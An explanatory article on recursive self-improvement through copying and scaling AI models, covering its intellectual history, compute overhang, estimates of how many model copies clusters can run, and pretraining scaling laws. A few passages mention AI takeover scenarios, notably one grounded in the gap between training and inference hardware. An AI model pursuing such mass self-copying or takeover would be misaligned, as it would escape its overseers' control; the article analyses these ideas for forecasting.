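# Recursive self-improvement through copying and scaling successful AI programs across networks

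## The argument that a successful AI program can multiply

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains run away or fizzle out after a few rounds. Ord notes that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having their systems design and build the next ones.

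Copying is one route to recursive self-improvement. Each human expert takes decades to raise and train, but a working AI program is a file that its owner can run on every suitable computer available. If the program can do research, the owner almost immediately has something like a large research staff. That staff might find ways to build a better program, or to run the same one on fewer chips, which would make the next staff more capable or larger.

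### What it takes to copy a model

One example is Llama 3 70B, a language model (a program that reads text and produces more of it) that Meta released in 2024. It is old by the standards of late 2026, but its figures are public. The "70B" stands for its 70 billion weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. During training, the computation that sets the weights, Meta's computers processed about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusted the weights little by little until the model predicted each next token well. This took a cluster of about 24,000 specialized chips, according to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post by devrandom on the forum LessWrong.

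After training, the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and it needs a few chips at most for one user. Training and inference both use compute, or computing power, which people measure in arithmetic operations or in chips.

At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, which a fast data-center connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in about two minutes. It is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta lets anyone download the weights. Other companies keep their weights secret but can copy them just as easily inside their own data centers. Running another copy, or instance, of a model often doesn't require duplicating the file, because each instance is a running session and many sessions can share a single set of weights in a machine's memory. The instances start out identical and differ only in what they have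 read and written since.

The argument is about copies that work as agents, meaning that each has a task that takes many steps and tools such as a code editor. For instance, an agent asked to speed up training software reads the code, changes it, runs the tests, looks at the results and tries again.

### The argument step by step

1. A program succeeds. Training yields a model that does some kind of skilled work about as well as a capable person.
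2. Copying it is cheap. The developer pays for training once, and each further copy costs only the compute that runs it.
3. More computers run more copies of the program, or a stronger version of it.
4. The extra copies, or the stronger version, do useful work.
5. Some of that work improves AI, through better training methods, leaner code or better chips.
6. The improved AI takes the place of the old one, and the cycle starts again from the copying.

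Each step matters only if the next one holds. A successful program (step 1) remains a single worker unless copying it takes few resources (step 2), and the copies sit idle unless computers are available to run them (step 3). Running more copies adds nothing if they all produce the same answer (step 4). Useful copies that only answer customers' questions may change an economy, but recursive self-improvement requires some copies to do AI research and succeed at it (step 5). Even successful research brings only a temporary gain if each round makes the next one much harder (step 6).

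People already use AI to improve AI. Ord lists cases in which AI found better optimization methods for training, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices (most of the arithmetic in these models), wrote code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. Ord calls these minor examples of partial automation, and the argument depends on much more than that.

The two options in step 3, more copies and a stronger version, can be combined. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* points out that a developer with twice the compute can run twice as many copies and can also use the same extra compute to train a better model, which gets more out of each unit of inference. If the better model yields, say, 20 percent more per unit, output rises 2.4-fold rather than twofold. This assumes that the price of AI work stays the same as the supply grows, which Epoch AI acknowledges is a simplification.

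### More systems, more capable systems, faster progress

People discussing the argument often treat three outcomes as one: more AI systems, systems that can do more, and accelerating progress. Any of these can happen without the others.

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from the late 1990s by the economist Robin Hanson, models a case in which only the number of machines explodes. Machines become able to fill human jobs, and their population grows as fast as the demand for labor. With parameters that Hanson considered conservative, world output goes from growing 4.3 percent a year, and doubling every 16 years, to growing 45 percent a year and doubling every 18 months. Growth then stays at that rate because the model deliberately leaves out step 5 by assuming that technology improves at a fixed pace whatever the machines do. When Hanson instead let technology improve with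 production experience, a small further shift of work from people to machines was enough to make steady growth impossible, and the growth rate kept rising.

AI systems can become more capable while their number falls. A larger model usually needs more computation per token than a smaller one, so a company that switches to it on the same chips runs fewer copies. Human researchers with growing budgets have repeatedly produced better models by making them larger, which does not require AI labor.

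Progress accelerates, in the sense used here, when each doubling takes less time than the one before. A measure of AI whose doublings take twelve months, then eight, then five is accelerating, while one that doubles every year for five years is not, even though it ends up 32 times as high. Progress could accelerate even if the AI workers never became more intelligent. Ord observes that several recent economic models assume AI researchers as good as human ones and track only how efficiently they run. Greater efficiency allows more researchers to run on the same chips, and more researchers find further efficiencies. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", as distinct from an intelligence explosion, and considers it a rough lower bound because the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

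### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the argument concerns machines that design machines. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby. People would educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, and guessed 1978 as the date. This part of the argument hardly depends on copying, since Good thought the machines would communicate so closely that whether they counted as one or several would be "a matter of definition".

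Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the reasoning its best-known form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

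Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) argues that the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal to train and the next one very little, because the contents of memory can be copied quickly from one machine to another. At most several thousand creative people were driving computer science forward at the time, so ten thousand copies of a human-level machine would come close to matching the whole field. The price of computing was halving every four years. With a machine workforce as large as the human one, it would halve every two, which would make further machines cheaper and shorten the interval again. With steady spending of ten million dollars a year, Solomonoff's equations reached infinity after about eleven years. Solomonoff took this as a sign that such equations eventually fail, and instead predicted at least hundredfold growth over the same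 period.

In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff preferred the stronger version to the extra copies. He wrote that two experts are worth more "in the same head" than side by side in a room, because the parts of one large machine can exchange everything they contain, while separate experts have to talk to each other.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled several loops in which computers produce the knowledge that improves computers. In the two results that bear directly on copying, progress followed an ordinary exponential curve when only the power of each computer grew in step with the world's knowledge, but went to infinity at a finite date when the number of computers also grew in step with it. Moravec also warned that much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it.

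Five years before Moravec's note, *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) examined copied workers. An upload is a computer model of one particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer consents to new copies as long as each could earn a life worth living. The copies need no upbringing or schooling, so they can work at once, and their number can grow as fast as factories make hardware and lenders pay for it. Copies of that one lawyer might soon make up a large fraction of the profession, at wages near the lowest that any such upload would accept. The limits on population become economic and political. Hanson was writing about copied people, but little of the economic argument depends on where the software came from.

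### Computers waiting for software

How quickly this could happen depends on how many computers are available when the program is developed. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) bases its argument on that point, and Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains the reasoning.

If hardware is the limit on AI, the first human-level system appears as soon as some project can just afford to run it. Few computers are left over for copies, and the population of AI systems grows only as fast as hardware does. If software is the limit, computers keep getting cheaper long after they could have run such a system, and the machines for many copies already exist when somebody writes the program. This surplus is called a hardware overhang, or compute overhang. If the price of compute halves every two years and the program arrives twenty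 years after a project could first have afforded to run it, a budget that would have run one copy runs about a thousand. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would be fairly gradual and a late one abrupt.

They also suspected that ideas in AI come largely in sequence, because researchers must wait for the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. Sandberg wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working for ten. Ten thousand copies of an AI could face the same limit, unless each copy also works faster than a person. Salamon (2011) accordingly listed speed and copying as separate reasons to expect a rapid transition after the first human-level AI.

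Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, likewise distinguished overhang from self-improvement, since copies spread across cheap hardware could outnumber humanity without any of them getting better. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, combined the two in one model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Spare hardware lowers the difficulty, and past a "crossover" point the AI itself supplies much of the effort. Bostrom thought a fast or medium-paced takeoff likely. The LessWrong reading guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, lays out the argument, though its writer does not accept it. One reader objected there that an overhang is a one-time event, probably used up already.

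Large language models complicate that objection because they fit neither of Shulman and Sandberg's cases. Training the best of them takes about as much hardware as a company can afford, which looks like the case without an overhang. But running one copy takes only a tiny part of that hardware, so a surplus arises even if no computers were idle beforehand, and does so again with each new model. As soon as training ends, the same cluster could run copies of the model, about a million by devrandom's estimate for Llama 3. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* had already based a takeover scenario on this gap between the hardware needed for training and for running a copy.

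Copying may not cause a sudden jump. The research group AI Impacts calls the argument from copying "deployment scaling". Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures a jump by how many years of ordinary progress happen in one step. It finds no compelling argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a large jump, but leaves the question open. Weaker models can also be copied, so many slightly worse ones may already be at work by the time a model good enough for independent research exists. devrandom concedes that a group of them might reach the same level earlier, at a higher cost per worker, which would make the overhang at the critical moment smaller.

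The most familiar image of the idea is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei based it on the computing clusters that companies were then planning, and described copies of the AI either working alone on unrelated tasks or collaborating as people do. The essay also discusses at length what would slow them down, such as experiments that take a fixed time and data that nobody has collected. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* focuses on AI research. It argues that soon after AI can fully automate that research, developers could run far more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones, and that software improvements alone might then keep AI advancing on existing chips.

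### Doubts about the copies

Copies need hardware that has other uses. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it odd to suppose that a company would give its training cluster over to artificial researchers, since it also needs chips to train the next model and run experiments. It adds that if the copies' ideas are only as good as those of the best human staff, the company does better to run no copies and more experiments. Copies may also duplicate each other's work. Commenters on devrandom's post asked whether intelligence adds up across instances at all, and *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, expresses doubt that hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year would be of much use outside certain sectors. Copies also share faults, since every session that runs on the same weights has the same blind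 spots. Hanson made a similar point in 1994, writing that a large family of copies would lack diversity of thought and do worse in creative trades, though the sameness might help in contract law. Devrandom counts identical weights as an advantage, because whatever a developer teaches one copy by further training can go to all the others at once.

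## How many copies of a model the available computers can run

How much these doubts matter depends on how many copies there could be. Making a copy takes minutes, so the number is limited mainly by the memory and computing power each copy needs while it runs.

### What an owner copies

The weights are by far the largest part of an agent. Running it also requires software that loads the model onto the chips and supplies its instructions and tools, but this is ordinary code and small by comparison. To continue a half-finished task, a copy needs the agent's memory of that task. Some of this memory is text, such as notes and files. The rest is the key-value (KV) cache, a store of intermediate results for every token the model has read or written, which saves the chips from reprocessing the whole text before each new token.

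Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, the file is 500 gigabytes, or 4,000 gigabits. Sending it to another machine takes 400 seconds over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and would take a little over an hour over a one-gigabit office line. In a data center, every machine that has the file can pass it on. If the number of machines with the file doubles every 400 seconds, it passes a thousand after ten rounds, or a little over an hour.

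The memory of a task, stored in the KV cache, is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which models in detail how chips run Kimi K2.6, puts the cache at about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of input. At that rate, 128,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel, would take up 4.5 gigabytes. An owner could send that in under four seconds to a machine that already holds the weights, and two agents would then continue from the same point.

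A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* imagines even smaller updates. Millions of copies would regularly download only the latest changes to the weights, which the commenter expects to amount to megabytes. When a copy came across something new or difficult, it would send a few kilobytes of text to a central group of chips, which would train the model on such cases and keep sending out the improved version.

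### What a running copy uses

A running model's weights sit in the chips' memory and have to move to the arithmetic circuits for each new token. Epoch AI calculates how long this takes on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which can move 576 terabytes per second. Moving Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, so a rack serving a single session would produce at most about 1,150 tokens per second, with most of its arithmetic circuits idle.

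A rack can serve many sessions with one pass through the model's weights, which engineers call batching. By Epoch AI's formulas, a rack running about 870 sessions, each reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000, produces about 667,000 tokens per second. This is 580 times the output of a single session, and each user gets tokens only a third more slowly. Beyond 870 sessions, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding more sessions only slows the others.

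These figures are idealized. Epoch AI added a common shortcut to its estimate, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, and adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs. This gave about 400,000 tokens per second per rack. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed users will accept, and at that speed a rack could run about 11,000 sessions at once, or 160 per chip.

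The number of chips needed per copy is not fixed. Epoch AI has written that one instance of a leading model needs a few dozen chips. That is true of the first copy, because the chips together have to hold all the model's weights. The next several hundred copies need little more than the capacity that the first leaves idle on those chips.

Long inputs considerably reduce the number of sessions. Each session has its own KV cache, which the chips must read again for every token they produce. Reading an input twice as long also takes more than twice the computation, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation, adding sessions to a batch stops helping at about 870 sessions when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, and at about 130 when they are 25,000. Agents are affected most, since an average request to a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens of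 input and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

Devrandom estimated that Llama 3's training cluster could run about 1.2 million instances. The main technical objection came from a commenter, who replied that memory would run out long before arithmetic capacity. If session memory took up half of the total, a million instances would need almost a million chips. With a model of 100 trillion weights, they would need around ten million chips even if session memory took up only one percent. Devrandom answered that training needs the extra memory too. The commenter disagreed, because chips can process all the tokens of a text at once during training, while a model that is writing has to produce them one after another.

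The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the model's design. Another commenter put the penalty for writing tokens instead of reading them at only three- to tenfold, and pointed out that companies' prices for the two differed by similar amounts. Designers have also shrunk the cache. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, so even a 128,000-token session adds less than one percent to the memory its weights occupy, though hundreds of such sessions still make a large difference. In Epoch AI's final estimates, chips serving requests with 128,000 input tokens produce about one fortieth as much output as chips serving requests with 8,000.

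### What a training cluster can run afterwards

A simple formula gives the number of tokens a training cluster could generate after training ends. Let N be the number of weights the model uses per token, D the number of tokens in its training data, and T the training time in seconds.

To produce one token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Training on a token takes about three times as many, because the chips must also work out how to adjust each weight. The whole training run therefore takes about 6ND operations, and a cluster that finishes in T seconds performs 6ND/T operations per second. Dividing this by the cost of generating one token gives the cluster's output in tokens per second:

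(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T

The model's size cancels out because the compute needed to run a model and the size of the cluster needed to train it, in the same time on the same data, grow in the same proportion. During training, the cluster processed D/T tokens per second, and generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on one.

Suppose a developer spends 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, training a model on 15 trillion tokens, the number Meta used for Llama 3. Generating a token takes about a third of the compute of training on one, so the same cluster can then generate about 5.8 million tokens per second. That is enough to run about 165,000 copies at 35 tokens per second each.

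Devrandom's figure for Llama 3 70B is seven times as high, although the amount of data is the same. Devrandom multiplies 24,000 chips by 2,000 tokens per second each to get 48 million tokens per second, then divides by 40 tokens per second per instance to get 1.2 million instances. By the formula, a cluster with that output would train on 15 trillion tokens in about eleven days. The two results are consistent because a cluster that trains the model in eleven days is about eight times as powerful as one that needs ninety.

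Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* derives the same formula in a slightly different form and applies it to future models. It starts from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which imply that getting the best model from a given amount of training compute takes about 20 training tokens per weight. Larger models are therefore trained on more data, and the cluster that trained them can run more copies. If a cluster spent a year training a model of 100 trillion weights by this rule, it could then run enough copies to produce about 200 million tokens per second.

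The rule also explains why training compute grows faster than the compute needed to run a model. If a developer increases both the number of weights and the amount of data tenfold, training takes a hundred times as much compute, but generating each token takes only ten times as much. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives a similar rule of thumb, that the compute needed to run a model once is roughly the square root of the compute needed to train it. An older post, *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, warned that the world might have to build new computers before it could run many copies of an extremely large model. The formula suggests this is less likely, because a developer that can train such a model in a few months already has enough computers to run a great many copies of it.

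This calculation assumes that chips work as efficiently in use as in training, and they usually don't. Epoch AI assumed in 2025 that chips running OpenAI's models achieve about 5 to 30 percent of their maximum arithmetic speed, while 40 percent is a common assumption for training. At 10 percent in use and 40 percent in training, the example's 165,000 copies fall to about 41,000. Reading also lowers the number, because the formula counts every token the model processes, including those it only reads. A copy that reads eight new tokens for each one it writes uses nine tokens' worth of arithmetic per token written, which alone would reduce 165,000 copies to about 18,000.

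An additional training stage, by contrast, can raise the number of copies. Developers now often follow the initial training with a long period of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. If this doubles the total computation and the developer still wants to finish in 90 days, the cluster has to be twice as powerful, so it can run twice as many copies as 3D/T gives.

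Finnveden also estimated the minimum number of copies that the world's AI chips could run. If the first model with roughly human abilities takes little compute to train, most of the chips are free to run copies of it. If it takes a lot, the training cluster itself is large enough to run a great many copies. The minimum falls somewhere between these extremes. Finnveden assumed that a quarter of the AI chips then in existence would go to such models and that training could last up to a year, and calculated a minimum of about 23 million tokens per second, or some 500,000 streams of 50 tokens per second.

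That is far more tokens per second than there are AI researchers in the world. Finnveden concluded that AI would come to do most AI research while a token was still worth less than a second of a researcher's thought. The early artificial workforce would then consist of many mediocre or specialized workers. A commenter who later returned to the post was less sure, because developers had since found that a model often performs better if it spends more compute on a single problem. The same chips could instead run fewer workers that each think for longer.

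### From copies to workers

A copy running at 35 tokens per second produces text several times faster than a person thinks and doesn't stop after eight hours, but it may need far more words than a person to do the same task. Comparing a cluster with a human workforce therefore requires deciding how many tokens make up a day's work, and the published estimates differ mainly in this choice.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run. It first estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5, its leading model at the time. The estimate based on ChatGPT's message traffic was about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

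Epoch AI then divided this by a person's daily output, which it estimated in two ways. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's capacity equal to 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may be worth more than a token from GPT-5, so the second method used software tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens. A full workday would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same capacity would equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

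*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) follows the same approach but considers only AI researchers. It estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and it counts 500,000 tokens as a day's work, the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. This gives about 20 million researchers, or 2 to 200 million if the tokens per workday could be off by a factor of ten either way. The capacity figure is probably low by now, since OpenAI has added many chips since Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. The tokens per workday are harder to judge, because eight hours of a model's output isn't necessarily equivalent to eight hours of a good researcher's work. The paper therefore applies its estimate only once AI systems reach expert level, and only if running them then takes about as much computing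 power as it does today.

An older method compares chips with brains instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models could perform about 10^25 operations a day, which by Carlsmith's figure is equivalent to only about 100,000 brains.

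The estimates differ because the methods use different figures for how much computation an AI worker needs. The brain-based figure is in effect based on the assumption that doing a person's work takes as much computation as a human brain performs. The token-based figures come from today's models, on the assumption that they already do the work wherever they succeed, with far less computation. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At about eight tokens per second, the speed of human thought, that is one to five trillion operations per second, several hundred times less than the brain.

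The table applies each yardstick to the cluster from the earlier example, which can generate 500 billion tokens a day.

| What counts as one worker | What it requires | Workers on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One session that never stops | 35 tokens per second | 165,000 |
| A person thinking for eight hours | 240,000 tokens a day | 2.1 million |
| Eight hours of METR's software tasks, done by GPT-5 | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 60,000 to 600,000 |
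| A day of AI research, as counted by Chan and colleagues | 500,000 tokens a day | 1 million |
| A human brain | 10^15 operations per second | 800, for a model of 70 billion weights |

Only the last row depends on the size of the model. A cluster that trained a model ten times as large on the same data in the same time would have ten times the computing power and count as 8,000 brains, but its output in tokens would stay the same.

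*Counting AGIs*, which reviews earlier estimates, shows that even token-based measures of human output vary widely. The researcher Tom Davidson calculated that the cluster that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could generate about 3 million tokens per second. He allowed 10 tokens per second for one person's thinking, speaking and writing, which gave 300,000 copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed 100 tokens per minute for a person's internal monologue, one-sixth of Davidson's figure. A person typing produces little more than one token per second.

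Davidson and Aschenbrenner also disagreed about future models. Davidson expected each generation to have ten times the weights and ten times the data of the one before, so the number of copies would grow tenfold each time, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. Aschenbrenner expected better methods to keep the cost per token flat while clusters grew, and estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents by the time AI could do the work of any remote employee.

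A worker-equivalent is a rate of work on tasks that the model can do, so none of these figures means that AI could replace that many people. Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because its models fail at many tasks however much compute they use. For those tasks, the number of tokens per workday has no meaning. *Counting AGIs* proposes an adjustment for tasks that a model can do only by using far more tokens than a person. If it needs a thousand times as many, the population is divided by a thousand, and 20 million researchers become 20,000.

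### More copies, faster copies or better ones

The same chips can run more copies each year, because developers keep finding ways to get equal performance from less computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 per year (a continuous rate of 1.17), after removing the effect of better hardware. At that rate, an owner who bought no new chips could run about three times as many equally good copies after a year. The estimate is based on a few open-weight models over a short period, and pooling it with three estimates of training efficiency lowers the factor to 2.5.

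*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a much higher rate, about tenfold per year. It counts everything that improves training, including larger training runs, and assumes as a baseline that developers use all of these gains to make inference more efficient. It notes that developers could instead let each copy think for longer, or run fewer but smarter models, which it expects would often achieve far more together than a larger number of the old ones.

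A company can also run fewer copies at higher speed. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second, on 6 percent of its compute. The forecast assumes that AI will by then have greatly improved its own efficiency and that the copies will run mostly on chips built for inference. Dean based the number of copies on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data, instead of on arithmetic capacity. At such speeds the chips must read the weights and caches hundreds of times per second for every session, so they can run fewer sessions at once. A million copies at 50 times human speed may therefore need more hardware than 50 million at human speed, though they would finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner.

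### How much the world's chips could run

Epoch AI has also estimated how many tokens the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The answer depends heavily on the length of the input:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
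|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Long agent tasks belong near the bottom of the table, but perhaps not at the very bottom, because Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange in which the model reads the whole input from the beginning. An agent that keeps its KV cache between steps reads only the new input, so the same chips can produce more output. The numbers would be lower for the best models of 2026, since Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model that April, is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. Including the other 60 percent of the world's computing power would raise them.

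Little of this capacity is idle. Epoch AI estimated that demand was 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second and growing roughly tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. It expected a shortage, especially for work with long inputs. A company that wanted millions of new research agents would therefore have to take most of the chips from other work.

### How many agents OpenAI's researchers use

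According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in mid-August 2026, whereas before June their total running time was less than the human staff's. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a tenth of the staff were using more than $7,000.

These numbers are far below the estimates of potential capacity. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, according to Chan and colleagues. If OpenAI's research organization had 3,000 people, 3.1 agent-workdays per person would total about 9,300 a day, compared with the 7 or 20 million workers its chips could supposedly support.

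Little of the difference comes from the units. A session that writes 35 tokens per second for eight hours produces about a million tokens, within Epoch AI's range for a day of software work. Figures for other companies are just as low. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens per day, equivalent to one such session.

Much of the gap arises because the estimates of potential count all the hardware on which OpenAI runs its models, and most of that hardware is serving about a billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a roughly even split that year between serving users and research. The research half isn't all available to agents either, because training runs and experiments also need it. OpenAI says that compute limits research progress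 and may become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear.

The rest depends on what agents can do without help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who has to check on each agent can't supervise a thousand of them. Extra agents are also of little use until somebody has worked out what they should do. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

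OpenAI's ratio also measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a serious bug. Epoch AI tried to measure output instead, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of the core contributors' working days contained changes estimated to total more than 24 hours of work, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

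## What one program gains from more computing power

More computers can also make a single program better, but not automatically. Moving a finished model to a bigger machine doesn't make it smarter, because its weights stay the same. The bigger machine can run more sessions, and perhaps run each one faster, but the model will still get wrong any question it always got wrong on the smaller one.

Extra compute can improve results only if someone uses it in one of three ways. The developer can train a larger successor. The user can let the existing model reason for longer before it answers, or have it try the same task many times and keep the best attempt. Unlike training, longer reasoning and extra attempts add to the compute needed for every task.

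### Training a larger successor

Pretraining is a model's initial training in predicting text, and developers track its progress with a number called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 at 50 percent, 1.39 at 25 percent, and zero at 100 percent. The model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a whole text, and a lower loss means better prediction.

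This loss falls quite predictably as training runs grow. Researchers call the pattern a scaling law, and its simplest form is

L = E + B / C^a

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, assuming the developer divides it well between model size and data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, B and a from smaller training runs.

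The 2022 Chinchilla study implies that the exponent a is small, about 0.15, so ten times the compute removes only about 30 percent of the loss above E. If a model's loss starts 1.00 above E, the gap falls to 0.70 with ten times the compute, 0.49 with a hundred times and 0.35 with a thousand times. Halving the gap takes about 90 times the compute. A developer that wants steady progress from compute alone therefore has to keep multiplying it, because adding the same number of chips every year brings a smaller gain each time.

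Models with a lower loss usually perform better on tasks, though this relationship is less exact than the scaling law. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicts the test scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, from their size and the amount of training data. The predictions came within two percentage points on four well-known multiple-choice tests and were off by four points on average across all the tests. Nobody has a comparable formula for the loss at which a model can do research by itself.

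A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the computation has much the same effect as tripling the developer's chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast methods improve: Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain a year, and a study of open models that found a gain of about threefold. With a = 0.15, a threefold gain each year would reduce the loss above E by roughly 15 percent annually, even if the developer bought no new chips.

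### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Leading companies rarely publish the loss of their models. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, the company's leading model of 2022. The models were tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase that had been kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Because loss is a logarithm, this means that the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) the models gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

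This is good evidence that pretraining still produces gains. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from compute, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

Steady growth in compute can't explain the change. According to the scaling law, a developer whose training compute triples every year should see its loss fall a little more slowly each year. To make the loss fall seven times as fast, the developer would have to multiply its compute by more than 2,000 each year (3 to the seventh power).

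But OpenAI's training compute may not have grown steadily. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computers it already had for several larger runs over five or six months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to improve on it. If gw is right, the line before 2026 was unusually flat, part of the drop since then is catching up, and the recent pace may not last.

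Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the line was so flat that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Part of the flatness could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz raises the concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch to longer ones would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits to having little test text.

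Critics also objected that OpenAI tested its models on code, a growing part of their training data. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. The three measures agreed closely, which weakens the objection, at least for open-weight models.

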